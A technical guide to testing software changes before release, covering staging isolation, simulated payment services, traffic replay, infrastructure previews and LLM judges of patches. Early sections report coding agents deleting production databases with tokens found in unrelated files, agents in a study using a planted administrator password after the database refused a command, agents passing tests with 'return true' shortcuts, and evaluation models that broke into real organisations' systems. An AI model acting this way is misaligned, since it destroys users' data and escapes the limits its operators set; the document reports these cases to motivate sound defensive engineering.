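In the testboxes, the wrong connections led to another test database, but they can also lead to production. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the production database. It did this with a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

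Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later, and its founder spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the deletion call is documented.

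Abdelwahab gives the provider's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but the token the agent used gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, while the older API that the agent called ran them immediately. PocketOS's founder wrote that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere. The API now has the same 48-hour delay.

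A similar case had occurred in July 2025 at Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts the programs it writes. The agent, while working in development, deleted a customer's production data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Replit incident to test whether the shared database had caused the loss. A user reports a broken search function, and the project's test set-up recreates a table in the database that the live site also uses. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. Agents based on five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, the tests used a temporary database and no records were lost. Running the tests was the right thing to do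 in both versions, so more careful instructions to test one's work would have made the loss more likely.

The same researchers examined 72 reported incidents in which agents caused real harm. In 62 there was no attacker, and in 23 the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, path or recipient. The sample includes only incidents made public, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. Wang and colleagues also found that a warning after each tool result reduced the harm for all five models if it named the hazard and its consequence. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write that warning, and once they do, separating the databases is usually better.

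Limiting the kinds of command an agent may use gives only partial protection. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, put production and staging data side by side in nine database systems and gave small open models tasks such as clearing staging. In Valkey, one of the nine, every new connection starts in the first database, which held the production data. In 23 of 432 trials with full rights, an agent told to clear staging emptied production instead because it hadn't switched to the staging database. In another 15, it used a command that empties every database.

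Using an account without the right to wipe a whole database prevented those losses. But when the researchers ran a staging cleanup against production with ordinary delete commands, neither reduced rights nor a filter for dangerous commands stopped it. The restricted account could still write to both staging and production data. An account that can write only to staging would address this mistake directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

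The protection from a restricted account depends on the agent having no access to other credentials. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in an application table, and agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database refused a command. The models were much smaller than those companies use for coding, so the rates may not carry over, but PocketOS's agent, which ran on a far stronger model, did much the same.

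### Keeping staging apart from production

The most direct protection is to give the staging run no credentials that production accepts. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a training lesson, shows this setup for an insurer's customer portal. Development, staging and production each have a deployment server with its own token. The job that releases to staging holds only the staging token, so the production server rejects its requests regardless of what the agent does.

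Anthropic uses separate servers for staging and production because its permission rules can match the names of a server and a tool but not the tool's arguments. If one server handled both environments and took the environment as an argument, a rule that allowed releases to staging would also allow them to production. After a release, the agent in the example waits five minutes and reads the rate of server errors. If the rate on any endpoint (an address that the service answers) exceeds 1%, the agent restores the previous version, so staging is also a chance to practice undoing a bad release.

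Abnormal AI's testboxes have real cloud credentials because some checks need live infrastructure. The safety of this setup depends on what those credentials can access, which the company doesn't describe. For example, the company uses a prefix within a real storage area. If the credentials cover the whole area, a delete command with the wrong prefix would remove other people's files.

Network limits still help when a credential leaks into staging. Stripe's *Minions* describes the company's coding agents, which produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week. Each agent works on a machine that is ready within ten seconds and has no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Because a mistake can affect only that machine, Stripe lets the agents work without asking for confirmation. Skipping confirmation loses little protection, since Anthropic's *How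 we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention the more they approved.

Approving an address can also allow more than intended. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Instructions hidden in a file made the agent send other files to that service with an outsider's key, which put them in the outsider's account. A proxy now rejects requests that carry any key other than the session's own. The shop needs a similar rule if its payment provider uses the same address for test and live payments and distinguishes them by key. Staging needs access to that address, so only the key prevents a test purchase from charging a real card.

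Separation can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some test machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and in three incidents a model got into a real organisation's systems. In August Anthropic found test runs the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

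The July report treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure. In September Anthropic also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away signs that the systems they had reached were real. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Unlike a coding agent testing a checkout service, those models had instructions to break into something. But the connection to real systems went unnoticed for months because everything worked, as it did with Abnormal AI's misdirected databases.

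Telling an agent in the prompt that it has no access to production does not block access, and it may even lead the agent to treat a real system as part of the test. Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs while they ran. A staging pipeline can automate the connection check. Before each run, it tries to connect to the production database and to an arbitrary outside address, and it continues only if both attempts fail.

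Finally, staging should hold only data that is easy to replace if deleted by mistake, such as synthetic records or database clones. Clones of customer data are still confidential, so a team needs to remove or replace the personal details before agents can read them. Production backups should be stored where staging credentials give no access. In the scripted part of their study, Kaya and colleagues found that the standard backup set-ups of four relational databases restored all the protected data after every mistake. They had made each backup just before the mistake, so in real use the latest orders might still be missing.

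### The retry passes in staging

The shop runs the payment retry in a shared-base environment. The head version of checkout uses a private clone of the orders database and calls the payment service in the base. That service uses the provider's test account, which accepts made-up card numbers, moves no money and answers every request in a fraction of a second.

The agent places 1,000 test purchases with the base version and 1,000 with the head version. Both produce 1,000 orders and 1,000 charges, with no errors and the same response times. The run shows that the new version starts, reads its settings and handles an ordinary purchase. But no reply took three seconds, so the second call to `charge` never ran.

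Running more purchases wouldn't reveal the fault as long as the test account always replies in time. Even if the account were as unreliable as the production system, a run of 1,000 purchases would have only an 18% chance of including a double charge, at the shop's usual rate of one in 5,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 15,000 purchases, and someone would still have to compare the charges with the orders.

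A good test plan would at least reveal the gap by requiring a log line that shows checkout retried a payment. The agent can't supply that line, so the item stays open. A plan that requires only a completed purchase wouldn't reveal the gap, because the agent can complete any number of purchases without triggering a retry.

To test how checkout handles a payment timeout, the pipeline has to leave checkout unchanged and use a simulated payment service that takes the payment but doesn't reply. The agent could also trigger this failure by cutting checkout's timeout to a few milliseconds. Checkout would then give up on charges that succeed a moment later, and the test account would list two payments for an order that the customer believes has failed. But `timeout=3` is written in the code, so changing it would mean testing a different program from the one the agent wants to merge.

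## Simulated services and replayed traffic

A simulated service imitates a service that the tested code depends on, so a team can cause failures on demand. For example, checkout code can connect to a simulated payment service over the network, just as it would to the real one.

### Fixed answers, recorded answers and working imitations

The simplest simulated payment service returns "paid" for every call. An agent can write one in minutes, and it is good enough to test code that only displays the result. It can't reveal a double charge because it keeps no record of earlier charges.

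Recorded answers are more realistic. A team records real calls and their answers, then replays the answers during the test. But changed code may make different calls. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for retesting programs built around language models, returns the answers for each type of call in the order they were recorded. If the code makes more or fewer calls than the recording contains, the replay stops with an error. The retry adds a call after a timeout, so a recording of the base version has no answer for it. The team would learn from the error that the change calls the payment service more often, but not what the service does with a second charge.

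*DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for rerunning decisions made by AI agents, also lets a tester replace a recorded success with a timeout. The timeout would make checkout retry the call, but the recording would have no response for the second call.

A working imitation keeps state. It records each charge, detects a repeated idempotency key and can list what a customer has paid. It can therefore answer calls nobody anticipated, but it takes longer to build and may have bugs of its own.

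### StrongDM's copies of outside services

At StrongDM, a small team has agents build software that manages users' permissions across connected services, and people neither write nor review the code. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents at first took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that subtler shortcuts will be harder to catch. The team now describes complete user tasks in scenarios, which it often stores outside the codebase, and runs them against imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Imitating a large outside service used to cost more than most teams could justify.

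StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* reports that the team runs thousands of scenarios per hour without the real services' usage limits or fees. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) writes that, as he understood it, the team gave a coding agent a service's full public documentation and had it write an imitation of the service as one self-contained program, with a simple user interface on top. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, added that the team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to call a service. These libraries already work with the real service, so if one fails with the imitation, the imitation is probably wrong.

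That check is valuable because agents could misread the documentation in the same way when writing both the product and the imitation. The product would then work with the imitation but fail with the real service. StrongDM also compares each imitation with the live service until it finds no more differences. It hasn't published how many differences it found, or how many faults reached customers despite the scenarios.

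McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Willison estimates that this comes to $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. But the figure covers all the agents' work, and a company that needs to imitate only a few payment calls would spend much less.

### A lost reply exposes the double charge

The core of a simulated payment service for the retry fits in a few lines:

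```python
class SimulatedPayments:
    def __init__(self, lost_replies=()):
        self.calls = 0
        self.ledger = []                  # every successful charge
        self.seen = set()                 # idempotency keys
        self.lost_replies = lost_replies  # e.g. {1}: lose the first

    def charge(self, card, total, key=None):
        self.calls += 1
        if key is None or key not in self.seen:
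            self.ledger.append((card, total))
            self.seen.add(key)
        if self.calls in self.lost_replies:
            return NO_REPLY               # checkout keeps waiting
        return "paid"
```

The test loses the first reply and buys shoes for 40 euros:

1. Checkout sends the charge. The simulated service adds 40 euros to its ledger and doesn't reply.
2. After three seconds checkout's timeout expires, and the head version sends the charge again.
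3. The second call has no key, so the simulated service adds another 40 euros and replies "paid".
4. Checkout confirms the order. The test adds up the ledger, finds 80 euros for a 40-euro order and fails.

The test has to read the ledger because checkout reports a normal purchase. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record for agents that restart after a crash. The record is an append-only log that a checker can search for any outside effect that happened twice.

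With another setting that ignores a call before it reaches the ledger, the same program covers lost requests too:

| What goes wrong | Base version | Retry as proposed | Retry with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One charge, order placed | One charge, order placed | One charge, order placed |
| First request lost | No charge, error page | One charge, order placed | One charge, order placed |
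| First reply lost | One charge, error page | **Two charges**, order placed | One charge, order placed |
| Every reply lost | One charge, error page | **Two charges**, error page | One charge, error page |

The last row is the worst for the customer, who pays twice and gets no order. It also shows that even with the idempotency key, a customer can pay once and see an error.

The simulated service makes a rare failure common. If it loses the first reply for 200 of 1,000 purchases, the head version charges twice for each of those 200. The staging run, also of 1,000 purchases, produced no double charges.

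### Checking the imitation against the real service

The corrected retry passes only because the simulated service ignores a repeated key, so the pipeline has to check that the real one does too. It can send the same calls to the simulated service and to the provider's test account and compare the results. For the retry, these calls matter most:

| Calls sent to both | What the real service might do | Consequence for the shop |
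|---|---|---|
| The same key twice | Ignore the key and charge again | The corrected retry still charges twice |
| The same key while the first charge is in progress | Return an error | The customer sees an error although the charge succeeds |
| The same key with a different total | Refuse the charge | A customer who edits the basket can't pay |
| The same key two days later | Treat it as new | A job that resubmits old charges bills customers twice |

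The second row shows the most likely case for the retry. If the bank is slow, the first charge is still running when checkout calls again after three seconds. The program above completes every charge instantly, so it can't simulate this until someone adds a delay.

Some behaviour of a simulated service is hard to compare with the provider's test account, because the provider won't drop a reply on request. The shop can use its own logs to find how often replies are late and how long they take. It should repeat the comparison regularly, since the provider can change its service without a pull request in the shop's repository. The test account may also differ from the live service.

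### Sending each request to three copies

Tests and scenarios check only what someone thought of. Traffic replay takes its inputs from real use instead, by sending recorded requests to a new version and comparing its answers with the old version's. A direct comparison produces many false differences, because even identical programs give different answers if these contain the current time, a random number or data that changed between two reads. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), an open-source tool, measures this noise with a second copy of the old version. For checkout, the method works like this:

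1. Record a sample of real requests and remove personal details.
2. Start one copy of the head version and two copies of the base version, A and B.
3. Send each request to all three.
4. Compare the head version's answer with A's, field by field, and count the differences.
5. Compare A's answer with B's in the same way. Both run the same code, so any difference is noise.
6. For each field, subtract the rate of differences between A and B from the rate between A and the head version. If little remains, ignore the field. If the remainder is clearly above zero, show an engineer some of the requests that caused it.

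The subtraction works on totals, not on single requests. Suppose each answer contains a random yes or no. A and B agree half the time, and the head version differs from both in half of those cases, so 25% of requests seem to show a fault in the new code. Over many requests, both rates approach 50%, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

How much has to remain before it means something depends on the number of requests. Suppose a field differs in 2.1% of 10,000 answers between A and B, and in 2.4% between A and the head version. If the two comparisons are independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

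```
sqrt(0.021 × 0.979 / 10,000 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0021
```

or 0.21 percentage points. The gap of 0.3 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. With 100,000 requests and the same two rates, the standard error falls to 0.066 points and the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

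An answer may have hundreds of fields, and each one can cause a false alarm. If the pipeline flagged every rise of 1.4 standard errors, an unchanged service with 200 noisy fields would set off about 15 false alarms. A stricter threshold avoids most of them but requires more requests to detect a small change.

The two comparisons aren't independent, because both use A's answers to the same requests. When A returns an unusual value, it differs from both B and the head version. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests differ in both comparisons. These cancel out, leaving 110 requests where only B differs from A and 140 where only the head version does. The gap of 30 requests now has a standard error of about 16 (the square root of 250), so it is 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.4. Pairing the results by request can therefore detect the same change with fewer requests.

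Statistics can't show whether a difference is intended. In a talk at the software conference QCon SF, an engineer who built a similar replay framework at Netflix said that a refactoring, which reorganises code, should change no behaviour, while a new feature should change it in a specific way. Replay results are therefore easiest to interpret for refactorings.

Comparing only checkout's responses would miss the payment retry fault, because the second charge doesn't appear in any of them. The comparison also has to include the calls checkout sends to other services.

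### Requests that write data

If the shop replays a purchase against three copies of checkout connected to production, it creates three more orders and charges the customer at least three more times. The replay can fail even if each copy has its own database. For example, a request to cancel order 812 fails if the database was cloned before that order existed.

*ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta platform that replays recorded requests, mainly to measure performance. A service under test may read from production systems because Meta can't copy data such as the connections among billions of users for each test. On Meta's largest programming platform, a layer in the client libraries discards writes to databases and caches, and other calls go through only if the service's owner has listed them as safe. This protects production, but code that depends on a discarded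 write may never run. Owners can redirect writes to a test database instead. ServiceLab treats requests as independent by default, but a service whose requests depend on each other can record them all and replay them in order.

Replaying requests that only read data can also cause harm. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that replaying old requests at Meta renewed the usage count of an outdated model, which delayed its removal.

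A more serious case, like the payment retry, involved a timeout. A change to a ranking service made it cancel a request after a timeout but left a background task running. That task could then use memory the service had already released, causing a crash. The change passed its checks before merging because ordinary traffic rarely reached that code. Later, a replay experiment sent enough requests through it to crash workers in the shared ranking service repeatedly. The content of the requests was normal, but the crash required a timeout at the wrong moment, and the replay had altered the timing by changing queues and response times.

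Replay had found a fault that the earlier checks missed, but it damaged a shared service in the process. Meta now uses three protections. It sends replayed calls to separate copies of a dependency where resources allow, stops an experiment when a dependency's health declines, and limits some calls to a few machines. In 90 days, the separate ranking copies had more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits, many from the same repeated crashes, without directly affecting workers that serve users. These copies need less than 1% of the capacity of the service they imitate. Monitoring protects less well because experiments typically ended about a minute after the first sign of trouble, and one malformed request can disable a worker immediately.

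Nadgowda and colleagues replay requests from the previous one to four hours and record between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 requests. At the higher rate, the shop would record about three of its 50,000 daily orders, so a small service should record nearly all its requests. Even a complete set of requests doesn't reproduce how they overlapped in time or how one customer's actions followed from another's.

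The shop can replay purchases safely by giving each of the three copies its own database clone and simulated payment service. All three services should lose replies for the same orders. Otherwise, different purchases would fail in A and B, and that noise would hide part of the effect. If the shop replays 10,000 purchases and each service loses the first reply for the same 100, the ledgers of A and B match, while the head version's ledger has 100 extra charges.

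### Performance tests before release

A code change can keep a service's answers correct and still make the service slower or more expensive to run. The usual test runs the versions from before and after the change on similar machines, sends both the same requests and compares processor time, memory, response time and errors. In one case at Meta, a developer unfamiliar with an advertising service added a function that copied a large data structure on every call. Meta's ServiceLab measured about 20% more processor use, and the developer removed the copying before the change was merged.

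Much smaller losses matter at Meta's size. Its platform for short server programs, FrontFaaS, runs on more than half a million machines, so using 0.01% more processor time takes up the capacity of over 50 of them. To detect a change that small, ServiceLab runs 25 trials of each comparison on machines with the same processor type, operating system version and data centre region. If the trials are independent, the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 25 trials reduce it to a fifth, and halving that would take 100. Most other services at Meta don't need this precision. Half of them use a single trial, and the median threshold for an alarm is 5%.

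Chow and colleagues give these results for FrontFaaS:

| Outcome | Changes |
|---|---|
| Flagged by ServiceLab | 5,560 |
| Flagged, and confirmed by the developer | 3,173 |
| Flagged, but a false alarm according to the developer | 823 |
| Flagged, with no clear answer from the developer | 1,564 |
| Missed by ServiceLab and found in production | 2,038 |

An estimated 21% of ServiceLab's alarms are false, and it misses an estimated 32% of regressions. The 32% figure leaves out slowdowns that production monitoring also missed or couldn't trace to a change. The most common reason for a miss is that the change adds a feature that has no recorded requests yet, which is a problem for any kind of replay.

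Because ServiceLab flags few changes, a developer who submits one a day would get a false alarm about once in twenty years. Agents could increase the number of changes, but even a company with 17,000 a day would get only two or three false alarms daily at the same rate, which is still manageable. Meta keeps the number down partly by regularly comparing a version with itself, which helps it choose the best statistical method for each service. Any significant difference in these comparisons is a false alarm. When Meta ignored its alarm thresholds, one metric in ten gave false alarms at least 40% of the time.

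An ordinary performance test would show almost no effect from the retry. One payment call in a thousand times out, so the head version makes 0.1% more calls, and even Meta's advertising service tolerates a rise of 0.5%. The effect becomes large when the simulated payment service is slow. If every call times out, checkout sends twice as many calls. If the mobile app also repeats each failed request, the payment service receives four times its usual load when it is least able to handle it. A performance test should therefore include a run with a slow dependency.

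### Previews of infrastructure changes

Some pull requests change servers, databases, network rules or permissions, which many teams describe in files alongside their code. Tools such as Terraform compare these files with the resources that exist and print a plan before they alter anything. A simplified plan for the shop might contain two lines:

```
  ~  checkout server    memory:    2 GB -> 1 GB
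-/+  orders database    encrypted: false -> true   (must be replaced)
```

The tilde marks a change to an existing resource. The other symbol means the tool will delete the database and create an empty one, because the cloud provider can't encrypt this type of database in place. The diff shows only that somebody turned encryption on, so the change looks like an improvement. A pipeline can search each plan for data stores that would be deleted and, if it finds any, stop before applying the plan.

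A preview's prediction can be wrong because the provider may refuse the change for lack of permission or capacity, or somebody may alter the same resource by hand between the preview and the release. The preview also can't show whether a new value is right. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep systems running, plants faults such as a wrong port, an unsuitable resource limit or an incorrect password in the files that specify how servers run a program. Each of these faults would look like an ordinary edit in a preview.

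The benchmark includes only faults that leave the application able to serve requests, so checking that the site responds wouldn't be enough to catch them. Its developers compare how the application runs under a test workload for five minutes before the change and five minutes after it. A staging run could make the same comparison.

A configuration change may leave the compiled program untouched, so it can also be unclear which services to test. Meta therefore records which configuration files each service reads while running, and tests only the services that have recently read the changed file.

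### Faults that appear only in production

Incident studies show which faults get past all these checks. Satarin (2023), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, summarises research by Ghosh and colleagues on 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Code bugs caused 27.0% of them, failing dependencies 16.4%, infrastructure problems 15.8%, deployment errors 13.2% and wrong settings 12.5%. Microsoft already tested its changes, so these shares describe only the faults that escaped. The study left out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete.

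A team that can't replay traffic for every change could start with changes to older files that developers have modified often. Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared 7,128 defects that open-source projects fixed after a release with as many that they caught earlier. The escaped defects clustered in older, frequently changed code, and the code's structure mattered less. The researchers used labels and wording in bug reports to infer when each defect was found, and a manual check of 400 reports found 3% misclassified.

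Load is hard to reproduce because a test never has as many machines as production. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason Meta also watches for slowdowns after release, using a system that can detect a 0.005% rise in processor use. For smaller companies, the harder thing to reproduce is more often the way requests overlap, such as when two customers buy the last pair of shoes at the same instant.

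Real data contain combinations that testers are unlikely to think of. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the Cassandra database that appeared after an upgrade only if someone had deleted a table's last column and a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block. A query for one row then returned two. The same steps gave the right answer on either version without the upgrade.

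Wrong settings often come from recent changes. Of the incidents caused by settings in the Teams study, engineers resolved 47% by restoring an earlier version and only 21% by correcting the setting. Testing settings changes in the same pipeline as code might have prevented some of these incidents.

The least familiar faults appear only when two versions of a program run at the same time. This happens during a gradual release, when old and new copies exchange messages or read each other's data, but most tests run only one version. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades of eight widely used systems. Developers caught 37% before release, and the rest surfaced in production. About two thirds of all 123 occurred because the old and new versions used different data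 formats or interpreted the same data differently.

Mismatches between software versions can cause outages and large financial losses. Han and colleagues attribute Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, which affected 1.4 million users, to a difference in data format between two versions of a control service. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, an incomplete deployment across eight servers activated old code that was no longer meant to run. *Everything but the Software* (2026) reports that the firm's system sent millions of orders while handling 212 from customers, and that the firm lost more than $460 million.

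Existing tests can expose many upgrade faults. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems' own tests could trigger more than 70% of the upgrade failures they studied if run during an upgrade between the right versions. For over 80% of the failures, upgrading between two consecutive versions was enough. The gain may be smaller in practice, since Han and colleagues report that the tool automating this approach triggered only a third of the failures. Han's group built a tool that generates new tests, favouring those that store unusual data in formats the upgrade changes. It found 15 previously unknown format faults in the latest versions of three storage systems.

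The corrected retry could develop a fault of this kind later. Suppose checkout builds its idempotency key from the order number, and a new version uses the order number and the total. Either version alone prevents duplicate charges. During the release, a machine running the old version charges a customer's card, but both replies from the payment service are lost and the customer sees an error. The mobile app resends the request to a machine running the new version, which sends a different key for the same order, and the customer pays twice. To catch this before release, the pipeline has to run both versions behind one address, drop the first two replies and check that the simulated payment service's ledger has only one charge.

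## Language models as judges of a change

Tests and simulations find a fault only if something triggers it. A judge model reads the code, so it can flag the second `charge` in the payment retry even if no reply is lost during testing. It can also compare a change with a request written in ordinary words. But it can approve a wrong change and give a convincing explanation, so a team needs to know how often that happens.

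### Google's filters before and after a repair

Google has an agent that tries to repair bugs in the company's internal code. Most of its patches are wrong, and an engineer has to read each one. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, therefore added a language model on either side of the agent, to predict which bugs it can fix and to judge the patches it produces:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug's title and description and predicts "success" or "failure". If the model gives "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. The prompt lists five signs of a fixable bug, such as a clear description, an exact place in the code and a small expected fix.
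2. The agent attempts the repair in at most 25 steps.
3. The pipeline builds the patched program and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files. It discards patches that fail, and also those where the agent's own last test run failed.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a fix specification, a list of properties that a correct fix should have. It sees the bug report and the original contents of the files the agent edited, but neither the patch nor the true fix.
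5. A second call to the same model compares the patch and its test results with the specification. It returns yes or no, an explanation and a confidence score, which the pipeline calculates from the probabilities of the words in the answer. A "no" scores zero.
6. The pipeline shows engineers either every patch with a "yes" or only those with the highest scores.

Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 bugs that people at Google had reported and later fixed. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and a patch counted as a success if it passed a fail-to-pass test that the agent had never seen. Their measure, filtered success@k, is the chance that at least one of k patches shown to an engineer is a success, counting only what the filters let through:

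```
filtered success@k = average over remaining bugs of  1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here n is the number of patches left for a bug, c is the number of correct patches among them, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of n. Suppose four patches are left and two are correct. An engineer who sees one of them at random has a 50% chance of seeing a correct patch. If the engineer sees two, the chance that both are wrong is 1/6, so the chance that at least one is correct is 83%. A bug with no patches left is excluded from the average, so a filter can score well by discarding nearly every patch.

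These are the results for a single patch:

| Filter on the patches | All 174 bugs | Only bugs predicted to be fixable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 21% (39 bugs left) |
| Build and tests | 14% | Not reported |
| Also a "yes" from the judge | 16% | 29% (33 bugs left) |
| Also a score in the top quarter | 21% | 35% (25 bugs left) |
| Also a score in the top tenth | 29% | 53% (12 bugs left) |

Without filters, about one patch in nine is good. With both filters at their strictest, one in two is good, but these patches cover only 12 bugs, and people have to fix the other 162 themselves. An average over so few bugs is also uncertain, with a standard error of up to 14 percentage points.

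Strict filtering discards many good patches. The agent fixed 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the prediction step kept only about 17 of those. Under the strictest judging, an engineer sees 16% of the patches that pass the hidden test.

### What the fix specification adds

Without a specification, the judge accepted 64% of the wrong patches, and with one it accepted 28%. These appear to be percentages of all wrong patches, including those that the build or the tests had already stopped. A breakdown of the judge's verdicts in the same paper implies that, of the wrong patches that reached it, the judge accepted 93% without a specification and 42% with one.

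The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification, because the judge without a specification read the agent's full record of its work, while the judge with one saw only the patch and the test results. Part of the improvement may come from the judge not reading the agent's account of its success. Even with the specification, only 30% of the patches the judge answered "yes" to were right, so the ranking by confidence matters more than the verdict.

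A specification can also contain the same mistake as the patch. One bug report asked for amounts without a decimal point only when a user chooses to spend points. The agent changed a constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The generated specification named the right function but didn't limit the change to that case, and the judge accepted the patch.

For the payment retry, a specification might require one more attempt after a timeout, an error page if that also fails, and at most one charge per order. The last requirement, which the engineer never wrote down, would expose the fault. But Google's method gives the model only the files that the agent edited, so the model couldn't determine whether the payment service recognises a repeated charge. A pipeline that has collected the operational context should give it to the model at this step.

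### Where judging helped and where it didn't

Google also tried the judge on bugs reported by machines, skipping the prediction step because these reports contain enough detail for a repair. One set had 198 null-pointer exceptions, crashes that occur when a Java program uses a value that isn't there. Engineers found 38% of the patches acceptable after the build and tests. The strictest judging raised this to 62%, while the plain verdict added little.

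Another 50 bugs came from sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Each bug had a test that reproduced it. Of the patches that passed this test, 50% were acceptable, and strict judging raised the share to 62%. An engineer shown four patches that passed the test would see at least one acceptable patch 74% of the time, a higher rate than with any of the judge's filters.

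The judge didn't help with the 17 data races in this set. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, and the result depends on which reaches the data first. The reproduction test alone raised the success rate to 3.11 times the unfiltered rate, compared with 2.43 to 3.04 times with judging. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that the judge accepts patches that add a lock. A lock stops the race, but an engineer may reject it if it holds up too much other work.

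These were 2025 models, and newer ones are better at reading code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, had review agents look for known bugs in old pull requests. The best agent listed 47.7% of the bugs in its first five comments with February 2026 models and 71.9% with July 2026 models. Finding bugs is a different task from ranking finished patches, so Google's figures wouldn't necessarily improve by the same amount. Still, a current judge would probably accept fewer wrong patches than Google's did.

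### Agents that try to refute each other's findings

Code review tools usually return a list of findings instead of a verdict, and engineers stop reading the list if many of the findings are false. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that addresses this problem by running a team of agents on each pull request. Some agents search for bugs in parallel, others try to rule out false findings, and the tool posts the remaining findings in order of severity. Anthropic's documentation for the tool, *Code Review*, adds that the agents can consult the full codebase and that their findings neither approve nor block a pull request.

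At Anthropic, the tool reports something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with 7.5 findings on average. For pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, it reports something in 31%, with 0.5 findings on average. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a production service's login system, and the engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed.

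A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing 17,000 changes would cost $340,000, so few companies with that many changes could afford to review every small one. Reviews can also run too long. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, summarises Anthropic's account of one pull request that went through more than 50 rounds overnight. Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The company also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score improves.

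Salesforce uses many narrow checks at MuleSoft, its unit for connecting business software. New checks only give advice at first. Cazalet, in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, describes the test a check must pass before it can block a merge. The team runs the check at least three times on the same set of old pull requests and counts only findings that recur in a majority of runs. At least 95% of these findings must be correct, the test must cover at least five repositories, and someone must audit a sample.

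In 30 days, Salesforce's checks ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 pull requests, and developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings. One check looks for changes that weaken other checks, such as a disabled rule or a CI step that continues after an error. Developers rejected three of its 369 findings. A broader check, meant to assess a change's effect on the wider system, had only 45% precision on 75 pull requests because it treated routine maintenance as a system-wide risk, so Salesforce held it back. A double charge caused by an unsuitable retry is closer to what the broad check was meant to find, so a team that keeps only its most precise checks may have none that would catch it.

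Repeating a check removes findings that appear by chance, but a mistake that the model makes every time will survive all three runs.

### Few disputed findings, but an unknown number of missed faults

Developers can dispute only what a tool reports. Suppose 40 of a team's changes are faulty and the tool flags 10 of them, all correctly. Developers would have no reason to dispute those findings, but the tool would have missed 30 faulty changes. The dispute rates of 1% at Anthropic and 0.5% at Salesforce therefore don't show how many faults the tools miss. They may also understate the false findings, since an engineer can ignore a comment without marking it as wrong.

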